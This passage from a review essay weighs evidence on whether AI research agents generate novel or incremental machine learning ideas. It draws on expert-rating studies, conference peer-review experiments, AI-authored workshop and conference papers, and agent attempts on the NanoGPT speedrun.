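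The participants could change details such as datasets and baselines, but not the core method. They made about three changes per project in both groups. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from:

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
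| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four criteria. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four, but with only 43 projects these differences could be due to chance. On novelty, a rough calculation from the individual reviews gives a human lead of 0.2 points, with a 95% range from an AI lead of 0.3 to a human lead of 0.7. The finished projects therefore don't support the claim that the agent's ideas are more novel. They are compatible with the ideas being equally novel, but also with a modest human advantage.

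Poor execution probably doesn't explain the drop. People with AI ideas worked about 19 fewer hours on average, but reviewers gave the code in both groups equal quality ratings and found the projects about equally faithful to the proposals. In six of the AI projects, participants ran a cheaper but less convincing automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human judges. Leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusions.

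Chenglei Si and colleagues think the main reason is that reviewers of a proposal have to imagine the results. Some had explicitly assumed that the experiments would succeed. Reviewers who had the results could see that a method barely beat a simple prompt or cost too much to run.

This explains the fall in excitement and effectiveness better than the fall in novelty, since the core methods had not changed. Disappointment with the results may have lowered the novelty scores too. Novelty and excitement scores had a correlation of 0.72 in the earlier experiment, so reviewers did not separate them cleanly. Alternatively, a full paper with baselines may make it easier to see how closely a method resembles existing ones. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

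### Ratings from 6,749 scientists

A much larger set of expert ratings comes from outside machine learning. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) contacted the researchers who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They excluded arXiv, partly because language models have trained on so much of it and partly because most of its papers do not test hypotheses in the classical sense.

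Bao and colleagues had a language model extract the scientific puzzle and its background from each preprint, leaving out the authors' own hypotheses. They then had 26 models propose hypotheses from this material and sent each author five, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea. They rated only AI ideas, so the study can't show whether people's ideas would have scored higher.

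Bao and colleagues found that when ordinary chat models proposed hypotheses for the same preprint, their hypotheses resembled one another more than those from any other group. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, produced more varied hypotheses, but the researchers could not establish whether these were more or less varied than people's. Every model, however, was less likely than people to propose a null hypothesis, which is a claim that one thing has no effect on or relationship with another.

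When an AI hypothesis was 0.1 closer to the author's own in cosine similarity, the author rated it about 0.3 points lower for novelty and 0.3 points higher for probability of being true. Authors were also more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even after Bao and colleagues accounted for the quality ratings. One extra point for probability raised willingness to adopt by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

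In contrast, the Stanford reviewers' overall scores for proposals correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). The two groups worked in different fields, but the Stanford reviewers were also judging somebody else's proposal, while the scientists were deciding whether to take up an idea themselves. People may favor risky ideas more when they won't have to spend a year working on them. If this explains the difference, a study that asks experts to score proposals will overstate how much they value novelty when they choose their own work.

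Bao and colleagues also tested whether software could replace the experts. They asked three language models to rate the hypotheses, and none of the models' ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any criterion. The models gave nearly every hypothesis a moderately high score. The standard automatic measures were all close to chance at identifying which of two ideas a scientist had found more novel.

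A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better, choosing correctly in 69% of pairs in biology and 64% in social science. Human reviewers at conferences agree on about 61% of pairs, so expert judgments are a noisy standard. Still, these results are a reason to be cautious about the 936-agent trial, whose novelty scores came from two language models.

### Single ideas and sets of ideas

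The Stanford reviewers found the agent's ideas more novel than people's, but Tang and Yang found agents' ideas closer to the literature and to one another. The simplest explanation for how ideas that resemble one another could still be rated more novel is that reviewers score ideas one at a time, and this explanation has good support.

Each reviewer in the Stanford study wrote fewer than four reviews on average, usually of a mix of human and AI ideas, so no reviewer could notice that the agent was repeating itself. The researchers, who had the whole pool, found that only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent wrote on each topic were distinct, and that new ideas became rarer as it went on. In the same experiment, then, the agent was highly repetitive and still earned higher novelty scores than people. Nobody asked people for 4,000 ideas on one narrow topic, and they would surely repeat themselves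 too, so this doesn't show that the agent is more repetitive than people.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares AI ideas with those in 11,683 published papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the journal Nature Communications. For each paper, Chen, Zhao and Cohan identified four to eight earlier works that it probably built on. Nine language models each read the titles and abstracts of those works and proposed an idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then labelled every idea, human and AI, with one of seven reasons for doing the research and one of seven kinds of contribution.

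Between 47% and 64% of the AI ideas, depending on the model, were meant to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. The main contribution was a synthesis of existing approaches in 23% to 39% of AI ideas and 5% of human ideas. People more often replaced one faulty part of a method or separated two things that earlier work had confused.

To measure how evenly a source spreads its ideas over the labels, Chen and colleagues use normalised entropy. If p(c) is the share of ideas with label c, then

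H = −(1 / log₂ 7) · Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c)

H is 1 if all seven labels are equally common and 0 if every idea has the same label. For the reasons behind the research, H was 0.93 for people and between 0.55 and 0.76 for the models.

A set of ideas can be narrow even when the individual ideas are good, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The labelling model rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as less generic than people's and slightly more specific about the problem to overcome. A reviewer would probably find each idea fine on its own, but the set relied too heavily on connecting and combining.

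Chen and colleagues may have encouraged this preference by prompting the models to look for gaps across the papers provided, which is close to asking them to connect the papers. They saw the same preference with other wordings, so the prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The preference also wasn't limited to one model. When Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the same earlier works, their ideas had an average similarity of 0.83 to each other, while the human idea had a similarity of 0.72 to Qwen's and 0.78 to DeepSeek's.

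### Expert judgment and text distance

Expert ratings and text distance probably measure different things, which would explain why AI ideas that experts call novel also lie close to their seed papers. The difference between single ideas and sets of ideas can't explain this, because expert ratings and distance from seed papers both describe single ideas.

One of the automatic measures that Bao and colleagues tested was the distance between a hypothesis and the text describing its background, which is much like Tang and Yang's distance between an idea and its seed papers. It was nearly useless for predicting which of two ideas an expert would find more novel. The test was in other fields and used a different embedding model, so it doesn't prove that Tang and Yang's measure would fail in machine learning. It does show that experts don't always find an idea more novel when it is further from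 its source text.

Text distance also depends heavily on the choice of reference papers. Tang and Yang chose the seed papers first and then looked for human papers that cited them. Chen and colleagues started from each human paper and worked backwards to its likely sources. In Chen and colleagues' data, the human ideas were more evenly close to all the sources than the AI ideas were, as one would expect when the human paper determined the choice of sources.

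Experts also misjudge novelty, because they can only compare an idea with work they know or find. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and asked them specifically to look for similar existing work. The experts concluded that 24% either paraphrased earlier work, matching its method step by step, or borrowed significantly from it. None of these credited the original.

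A reviewer asked only for a novelty score may not search this hard, though 80 of the 298 Stanford reviews did link to existing papers to argue that an idea was not new. If the reviewers missed more borrowed ideas among the AI proposals than among the human ones, the agent's lead would be overstated. The 24% figure covers only AI documents, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

### Proposals and finished papers

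The difference between proposals and finished work explains part of the conflict. The agent's lead on novelty disappeared once people carried out the ideas, so a study of proposals will tend to make agents look more novel than a study of results would. This difference can't explain the closeness that Tang and Yang found, because they also studied agents' proposals.

They compared those proposals with human papers, however, as did Chen and colleagues. A paper takes months of work, during which its authors may replace the original idea with a better one. The Stanford team compared AI proposals with human proposals, but the human ones took an afternoon. An agent's ideas could easily be more original than a student's afternoon proposal and less original than a published paper, so both results could be correct. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, but measuring how much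 would require the same judges to score the same AI ideas against both baselines. The Stanford team planned a similar test, comparing AI ideas with papers from a leading NLP conference.

### Models and prompts

Differences between models and prompts seem to explain less. The Stanford agent and the agents that Tang and Yang tested used different models and instructions, but both repeated themselves.

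Prompts and agent design can nevertheless move individual ideas far from the seed papers. In Tang and Yang's later data, ideas from the plain one-step prompt were an average distance of 0.265 from the seed papers. Agent Laboratory's ideas averaged 0.382, close to the 0.410 for human papers. Agent Laboratory is told to produce something unlike anything seen before, and this instruction, perhaps helped by the system's ability to search for more papers, moved its ideas away from the seeds. But its ideas were also the most tightly clustered of the five set-ups that Tang and Yang tested.

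The evidence on reasoning models looks contradictory. Bao and colleagues found that these models produce more varied hypotheses. But when Chen and colleagues turned on reasoning mode in two models, the models' ideas became narrower, as the share that connect separate lines of work rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The comparison by Chen and colleagues is cleaner because only the reasoning changed, whereas the models that Bao and colleagues compared also differ in size and training. But it covers only two models, neither among the strongest. The two studies also measured different kinds of variety. Bao and colleagues measured how much hypotheses about the same preprint differed in meaning, while Chen and colleagues counted how often each type of idea appeared across thousands of papers. A model that reasons for longer could propose connecting a different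 pair of methods every time. Its ideas would then be more varied in content, but nearly all of them would still be proposals to connect two methods.

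## The view that human machine learning research is just as incremental

This view rests on three claims: most machine learning papers by people are small variations on earlier work, conferences reward such papers, and agents should be compared with the typical paper instead of the few that people remember years later. People who accept these claims will think critics hold agents to a standard most researchers don't meet. Still, evidence about human papers alone can't show that agents are no more incremental than people, because agents' work could differ even less from earlier work.

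### How much does a typical paper change?

No study seems to have counted how many machine learning papers are small variations. The closest evidence comes from citation-based measures of disruption. A common one is the CD index:

CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) explains that a score of 1 means a paper has made its predecessors obsolete, and a score of −1 means it has consolidated them. Suppose 12 later papers cite a new training method, 9 of them also cite the older methods behind it, and 8 others cite only the older methods. The new method scores (3 − 9) / (3 + 9 + 8), or −0.3, as expected for an incremental paper.

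Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tried this on 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. It did not work well because Huang counted only citations between ICLR submissions, and there were too few of them. The index covered only 35% of the papers, and the scores clustered near 0 and 1. Scores near 1 would mean that a large group of conference submissions made their predecessors obsolete, which is hard to believe.

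A newer measure follows chains of citations to give each paper two vectors, one for the earlier work it builds on and one for the later work that builds on it. The paper's score is the cosine distance between them. The measure covered 62% of the papers. When one of the most-cited 2% of papers is paired with another paper, the highly cited one scores higher 83% of the time. The yearly average was highest in 2017 (0.823) and lowest in 2024 (0.747), though Huang describes the trend as essentially flat.

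No score marks the point at which a paper becomes incremental, so a flat trend would fit a field that has always been incremental as well as one that has always been inventive.

Huang also labels 22% of the papers as "catalysts" that redirected later research in some way. The other 78% are not necessarily incremental, because these shares depend on where Huang set the cut-offs, and some of the tests measure a paper's topic more than the paper itself. For example, a paper counts as a "topic initiator" if its topic's average share of ICLR papers over the next three years is at least double the average over the previous two. Every paper on that topic in that year passes the test, regardless of what it contributed.

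Two of the prize-winning papers that Huang examined, both about generating data with diffusion models, ranked at only the 26th and 8th percentiles for disruption, because later work stayed close to what came before them. This may be a flaw in the measure. It may also mean that the field gives some of its highest honours to papers that continue an existing line of research, which would support the view that human research is just as incremental.

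Whether science as a whole has become more incremental depends on what "incremental" means. *Innovation by Displacement*, which is not specific to machine learning, finds that between 1965 and 2020 papers that combine ideas in unusual ways became more common, while papers that displace earlier work became rarer. Among 2,461 papers that exist in several versions, when a later version combined ideas more unusually, it also tended to displace less earlier work.

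Studies of what papers contribute are more useful here. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that people often replaced one faulty part of an existing method. In the 936-agent trial, about 90% of the accepted human papers on continual learning made at least one new contribution, such as a method or a benchmark. These findings are compatible, since the typical accepted paper probably contains something new, and that is often a repair or an addition to an existing method. "Small variation" seems a fair description of many such papers, as long as it doesn't mean they add nothing.

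### What reviewers reward

Conferences ask for originality without saying much about how large a step they expect. NeurIPS, for instance, asked reviewers about originality on its 2021 review form but did not define it there, referring them instead to separate guidelines. ICLR reviewers score a paper's contribution, soundness and presentation separately, and *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) finds that the overall rating follows the contribution score most closely and the soundness score next. A paper can make a valuable contribution without being deeply original, for example by providing a large and careful benchmark.

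There is no good figure for how often reviewers call a paper incremental. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) comes closest. It used a language model to list the criticisms in 299,168 ICLR reviews, about seven per review, and then to identify the problems that more than one reviewer of a paper had raised. About 36% of these shared problems involved clarity, novelty or reproducibility in 2025, compared with 22% in 2027. The share involving novelty alone is almost certainly lower, since both figures also include clarity and reproducibility.

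The share of novelty complaints fell while the total number of shared problems rose. For 2026 and 2027, the two years that Gusev considers directly comparable, a rough multiplication suggests that the average number of novelty complaints shared by a pair of reviewers rose from about 0.17 to 0.24. The share would then have fallen because agreement about other problems grew faster, not because reviewers care less about novelty than they used to. Many reviewers probably had help from language models, since a detector flagged 63% of the 2027 reviews as written or edited by one. Gusev cites earlier work which found that ICLR reviews written with such help mention originality less.

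On Huang's evidence, conferences favour neither incremental nor disruptive papers. Accepted and rejected papers were almost equally disruptive on average (0.760 and 0.762), and reviewers' scores had practically no correlation with later disruption (−0.003).

Reviewers may favour popular subjects, however. They gave work on text-to-video generation and vision transformers high scores relative to how disruptive the papers later proved, and gave work on quantum machine learning and active learning low ones. An author who noticed this would have a good reason to work where many others already do. The field's papers would then cluster more, which is one of the criticisms of agents.

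Research on other fields also gives some reason for caution. Huang cites a 2017 study by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan as evidence that journal reviewers penalise novelty. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to adopt AI hypotheses that resembled their own. Neither finding shows that machine learning reviewers behave the same way, and Huang's figures suggest that any penalty for novelty at ICLR is small.

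### Two committees, the same papers

The NeurIPS experiments show that acceptance is limited evidence of a paper's quality. In 2014, two committees independently judged 166 submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that they agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted, compared with about 23.5% if they had chosen at random.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a larger version from 2021. The organisers duplicated a tenth of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair (the person who oversees a paper's reviews), without telling them about the experiment. Of the 882 papers still in the running when the first reviews came out, 203 received split decisions, or 23.0%. The committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average. If each had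 accepted papers at random with that probability p, the expected share of split decisions would have been

2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 35%

The committees did better than chance, but not by much. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time (50.6%).

The committees disagreed even more about the top papers. One set of committees picked 29 papers for talks or other special recognition and the other set picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. The human baseline in AutoHRS used ideas from ICLR papers that the organisers had picked for talks. If ICLR's choices are about as unstable, many of these "leading" papers are not clearly better than the other accepted ones.

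The organisers later asked area chairs about the split decisions. In 48% of the responses, the chairs said the paper could have been either accepted or rejected. In some other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as very similar earlier work. So whether a paper seemed original could depend on who reviewed it.

Random decisions also give researchers a reason to divide their work into small papers. Suppose every paper has a one-in-four chance of acceptance, however ambitious it is. A researcher who submits four modest papers in a year has a 68% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.75⁴), while a colleague who spends the year on one ambitious paper has a 25% chance. This is a plausible explanation of why people choose safe projects, but it is an inference, since the experiments measured how often committees disagreed and did not test whether reviewers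 preferred small steps. Authors may not reason this way, since Beygelzimer and colleagues found that in 2021 their median estimate of a paper's chances was about 70%.

### An AI paper at a workshop

Workshops are a sensible place to look if the right comparison is with ordinary human work. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report on three AI-written papers they submitted to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better". The workshop had 43 submissions, and reviewers knew that some might be AI-written but not which ones.

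One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of ten. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers scored below the threshold. The team had agreed in advance to withdraw any paper that succeeded, so the organisers never did the final review, in which they could still have rejected it (Sakana AI, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*, 2025). According to Yamada and colleagues, the organisers later said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

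In the successful paper, the system tested a regularizer that penalises large changes in a network's internal representation from one step of the input to the next. The penalty was meant to help the network handle new combinations of familiar parts, but it didn't help in tests on made-up arithmetic expressions. Reviewers liked the clear account of the failure but wanted a better explanation of why the penalty was expected to work, as well as tests on other kinds of network and other tasks.

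The team published two reviews. Neither reviewer complained that the idea was too small, and one called it simple and interesting. This supports the claim that some human venues accept small ideas. But the workshop had asked for negative results, so it was more likely than most venues to accept a modest idea that had failed.

The team itself was less favorable, judging the paper a borderline accept for the workshop and none of the three good enough for the main conference. When they checked the code, they found that about 57% of the test data may also have been in the training data. The paper also had the wrong citation for a standard type of network and an incorrect interpretation of one of its figures. In their list of the system's limitations, the team wrote that future versions would have to move beyond "preliminary or incremental scientific results".

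The team also selected heavily from the system's output. The system produced about 20 ideas, then about 20 more after the team changed its instructions to favour real-world applications. The team chose three of these, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript from each set of runs. They compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit, which is partly fair. But the experiment was designed to show that the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it does.

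Even with this selection, the result is weak evidence of how the system compares with workshop authors. If three typical human papers each had an independent 70% chance of acceptance, in line with the workshop's acceptance rate, at most one would get in about 22% of the time. One success in three is compatible with the agent's chosen papers being typical of the workshop or a good deal worse. Sakana AI has since said that the accepted paper scored higher than 55% of the human-authored papers, but this describes only the best of the three submissions and should be reported alongside the other two.

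The version published in Nature in March 2026 is more restrained, with Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) presenting the result as an example of an AI-generated paper passing peer review, "albeit one with a lower bar". In a closely related text, Yamada and colleagues list naive or underdeveloped ideas among the system's common failures and say it is unclear how far AI systems can produce ideas that resemble great conceptual leaps. Hardly any workshop papers contain such a leap, so this limitation does not distinguish the system from the people who write them.

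### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, provides a larger sample. Each paper had to have an AI system as its first author, and people could be co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. Three language models reviewed the complete ones, human experts read the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48. Nearly two-thirds of the complete submissions were about AI and machine learning.

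Authors had to state how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages, from the hypothesis to the writing. AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that the better work involved more human guidance, but chance could easily explain the difference, since it means about 7 accepted papers instead of an expected 11. AI had done most of the work at every stage in nearly the same share of submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

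People contributed more to the hypotheses and experimental design than to the analysis and writing. This makes the conference a poor test of AI originality, because some of the better ideas may have come from people. Several authors still complained about their AI's ideas. One said the AI struggled to come up with anything novel or complex beyond the templates it had been given.

AI did most of the work at every stage of a study of simulated job markets, which one human reviewer, an economics professor, called "a really interesting paper in a fast-developing area". But human reviewers also found some of the conference's research technically correct but lacking in creativity. Reviewers say much the same about many human papers, and the conference had no comparison group of human-led papers, so there is no way to tell whether those papers would have drawn this criticism less often.

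Neither the workshop papers nor the accepted papers at Agents4Science represent an agent's average output. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, addresses this by reporting all five consecutive runs. In each run, the operator set a broad area (the use of new technology for societal problems), and the agent chose its own question and wrote a paper. AI reviewers from two other model families judged all five papers to be at or near workshop level.

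This is better evidence about a typical run than the best of several manuscripts would be. However, AI reviewers may not apply the same standards as human workshop reviewers. Fujimura had also used 13 earlier runs to improve the instructions, which tell the agent to avoid studies that merely confirm a known concern or apply an existing measurement to a new target. Human researchers publish both kinds of study, so the agent worked under stricter rules in this respect.

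### Reviewers also object to small steps

Conference reviewers do criticize papers for being incremental. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) collects remarks about novelty from ICLR 2026 reviews. One reviewer dismissed a paper on object detection as "primarily procedural integration of existing components", which is almost exactly what critics say about agents' ideas. Another thought that a paper's theory was not very novel but still found part of the discussion useful. A third praised a paper for being unlike most of the ICLR papers they had seen in recent years, which implies that most papers lack originality.

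*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) examines how ICLR reviewers judge novelty. Some give a single verdict on the whole paper, while others compare each claimed contribution with the closest earlier work. The study shows that some reviewers take novelty seriously, but it can't show how often reviewers criticize papers for lacking it, because it selected 200 papers whose reviews discussed novelty at length.

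*The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) proposes forbidding reviewers from rejecting a paper because its novelty is "insufficient for a top venue". Applying an existing technique to a new problem would be novel enough, as would replicating a result under different conditions. Only literal copies and trivial changes of settings would fail. The proposal is evidence that reviewers do reject papers for being incremental. Most of the agents' ideas discussed so far, including "PolyWalker", would probably meet its standard.

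The more serious difficulty is that even if conferences tolerate small steps, this doesn't show how large people's steps are or how they compare with an agent's. Showing that people are just as incremental requires measuring both groups in the same way. Tang and Yang did this with text distance, and the organisers of the 936-agent trial did it by counting new contributions. Both found that people were less incremental, although neither comparison was well matched.

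The best support for this view is the follow-up to the Stanford experiment, in which finished projects based on human and AI ideas scored about the same for novelty. The human ideas were fairly ordinary and came mostly from graduate students. The claim that people are about as incremental as agents is plausible for ideas like these, but much less so for papers accepted at a main conference, where reviewers sometimes, if inconsistently, reject work for lack of novelty.

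The critics have a similar problem, because an agent's paper can be poor without being especially incremental. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors gave the agents' two papers 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, and no other criterion scored higher for either paper. They noted that the work relied heavily on earlier research, but they also found new datasets and some new methods. Both papers were clear rejections, and the lowest marks were for clarity in one and quality in the other.

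## The view that small improvements are how the field advances

On this view, most progress in machine learning is the sum of small gains, so an agent that only makes existing methods a few per cent better is doing the work that matters. Schmidgall and Moor, who built AgentRxiv on this idea, write that progress typically comes from "incremental improvements that collectively advance our understanding of complex phenomena". *Automated Machine Learning Research via Agentic Exploration with Human Oversight*, an ICLR workshop paper, goes further and makes small steps the purpose of its system, which it describes as "automated incremental machine learning research". The agent invents components for neural networks, compares them with established baselines and looks for patterns among the ones that work, while people verify the evaluation.

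The arithmetic behind the argument is simple. Efficiency gains multiply, so twenty independent changes that each make training 3% more efficient give

1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81

Twenty changes that each raise efficiency by 3% together raise it by about 81%, which few single ideas do. If only seven of them work on other models and datasets, the gain there is about 23%. The view therefore depends on small gains holding up outside the test where they were found and still working when combined. It also depends on most past progress having come in small steps, which is disputed.

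### Six known improvements in one system

*Rainbow: Combining Improvements in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) is the classic success of this approach. It combined six separately published improvements to DQN, a program that learns to play Atari video games by estimating the future score that each possible move will bring. Across 57 games, the combined program's median score was 223% of a human player's, compared with 79% for the original DQN and 164% for the best earlier variant.

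They then ran an ablation, removing one component at a time to see how much each contributed. The median score fell sharply without prioritised replay, which makes the program revisit surprising experiences more often, or without multi-step learning, which counts the rewards from several moves at once. Removing double Q-learning, a correction for over-optimistic estimates, made little difference, although it had clearly improved DQN when added alone. Hessel and colleagues suspected that another part of Rainbow was already holding the estimates down.

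Rainbow shows that combining known improvements can produce a large advance, and that an improvement that helps on its own can add almost nothing once others are in place.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-documented example of progress by small steps is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors. Contestants start from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and train it on text from the web until its average loss on text it has not seen reaches 3.28. The loss on each token (a word or part of a word) is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 27. Keller Jordan explains in *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's public code repository, that the target matches an earlier reproduction of GPT-2 by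 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. If the 45-minute baseline counts as the first record, each later record cut the time by an average of 4.4%.

The steps have become smaller. In a second study, METR (2026) found that no change after about record 19 contributed more than 8%, although together these changes cut the time by 57%, or about 1.3% per record. Two prolific contributors told METR that they spent most of their hours on ideas that failed. METR estimates that each 1% gain takes roughly 16 hours of human work, and that this has stayed fairly stable even as the records have become harder to beat.

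A burst of progress on the NanoGPT speedrun fits the view particularly well. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the record falling from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds in 2025. In the comments, the person who made most of these improvements called them "pretty surface level" and said they had only been looking at language models for six months, in their free time.

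METR also rated how obvious each idea was. Shallow and moderate changes, such as tuning a setting or adapting a known technique, produced about a 21-fold speedup, out of 31-fold overall. Because speedups multiply, deeper changes contributed a factor of only 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, the shallow and moderate changes supplied 89% of the progress (ln 21 / ln 31). These ratings are one researcher's judgment, made with an AI coding assistant, so the exact share could easily be different.

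### The larger ideas in the speedrun

METR rated one idea as a breakthrough. This was Muon, a new optimizer, which is the rule for turning a network's errors into changes to its weights. Muon takes the proposed changes to a whole matrix of weights and evens them out so that a few directions don't dominate. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts in different directions, and Muon pushes them all towards 1 by applying a polynomial several times. In the baseline from Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a later test of agents by a company that trains AI models, each singular value s becomes

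2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵

A value of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after one application and about 1.00 after two.

According to the record table in *modded-nanogpt*, Muon cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a 1.26x speedup equal to nearly eight successive gains of 3%. But the previous record had cut more time, from 45 to 31.4 minutes, by tuning the learning rate and adding rotary embeddings, an existing method for representing the order of words.

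Other deep ideas came late in the contest. Record 58 introduced a new form of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate tokens to one another. Record 62 gave the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens. People were still inventing things after dozens of small refinements, and the refinements may have helped them see what to invent.

But most of the speedrun's gains came from ideas developed elsewhere. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries supplied a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted techniques 3.0-fold, and ideas invented within the speedrun only 1.6-fold. Record 12, for example, gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for computing attention efficiently. The switch was a small step for the contestant, but someone else had done the difficult work of building the tool. METR estimates that an invented change took about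 eight times as much effort per 1% gain as a copied one. If everyone only copied existing techniques, the field would presumably run out of techniques to copy.

### What agents have added

By April 2026, four speedrun records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of them as deep, but noted that four randomly chosen recent human records would look much the same. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled code was silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

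Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger effort on a separate track of the contest. There, the model and data are fixed, and contestants change the optimizer and related settings to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. Two agents, Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Opus 4.7, made about 10,000 runs over two weeks. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

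The agents had human help with this. They could read the human contestants' submissions, and the company's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. Claude Code's best recipe relied on Contra-Muon, a human-made variant of Muon that the agent found only after the staff had restarted it. In one session, the agents could test only ideas that had passed a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

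For its August test, Prime Intellect cut off internet access, partly because it suspected that agents had been focusing too much on existing submissions. It ran 18 models from a baseline of 3,290 steps, when the latest claimed human record was 2,600. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the claimed record. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

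The models mostly found similar ideas, and the stronger ones got further because they ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests, kept weak gains that might add up, and revisited rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe changed. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that hurt individually but helped together. Kimi K3 removed two components that had once set records but that a later change had made useless. Combining many small improvements is evidently a skill in itself, and models differ greatly in it. The ranking of models with similar scores is less certain, since two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day.

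METR gave six agents a harder starting point, record 78 of the original contest, by which time people had already found most of the easy improvements. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 on model calls and computing. Opus 4.8 got a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, equivalent to one or two human contributions. Two older models made no real progress.

To compare costs, METR defines an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. If people charge $150 an hour and need 16 hours per 1%, each 1% costs them about $2,500 after rounding. The horizon is then the budget x at which

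agent's gain in per cent = x / 2,500

The agent is a better buy than a person only below this budget. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if human work is priced at $1,000 per 1%, and rises to $14,400 at $10,000 per 1%.

The comparison also counts the agents' computing costs but not the human contestants', and computing made up about 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR considers the human computing costs negligible because the two contributors it interviewed had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on all their records. A less wasteful set-up would make the agents look cheaper, but METR doubts that it would make their total gains much larger. Newer models might do better, since Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8 on Prime Intellect's easier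 task.

Karpathy's autoresearch applies the same approach to a different small language model. As Kirgis and colleagues describe it, an agent edits the training code in a short loop, with an automatic score used to determine whether each change helped. Karpathy reported in March 2026 that an agent had tried about 700 changes over two days and found about 20 that worked. Together, those 20 changes cut the time to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The speedup was 12%, or about 0.6% per change, so twenty real improvements can add up to much less than in the 3% example.

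### Are the small gains real?

A gain of 1% is easy to confuse with luck, because the same training code gives slightly different results each time it runs. When METR reran the final code from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, their apparent progress disappeared. Prime Intellect guarded against this by requiring eight runs with fixed random seeds and an average loss slightly below the target. A recipe that only just matched the target would pass by luck about one time in a thousand.

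Many published improvements have not been tested so strictly. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim examined metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together in a numerical space. Papers over four years had claimed large advances, some more than doubling the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. But newer methods often used a better underlying network than the older ones, and researchers had chosen which version to report based on its test results. When Musgrave and colleagues compared the methods under equal conditions, the improvements over time were marginal at best.

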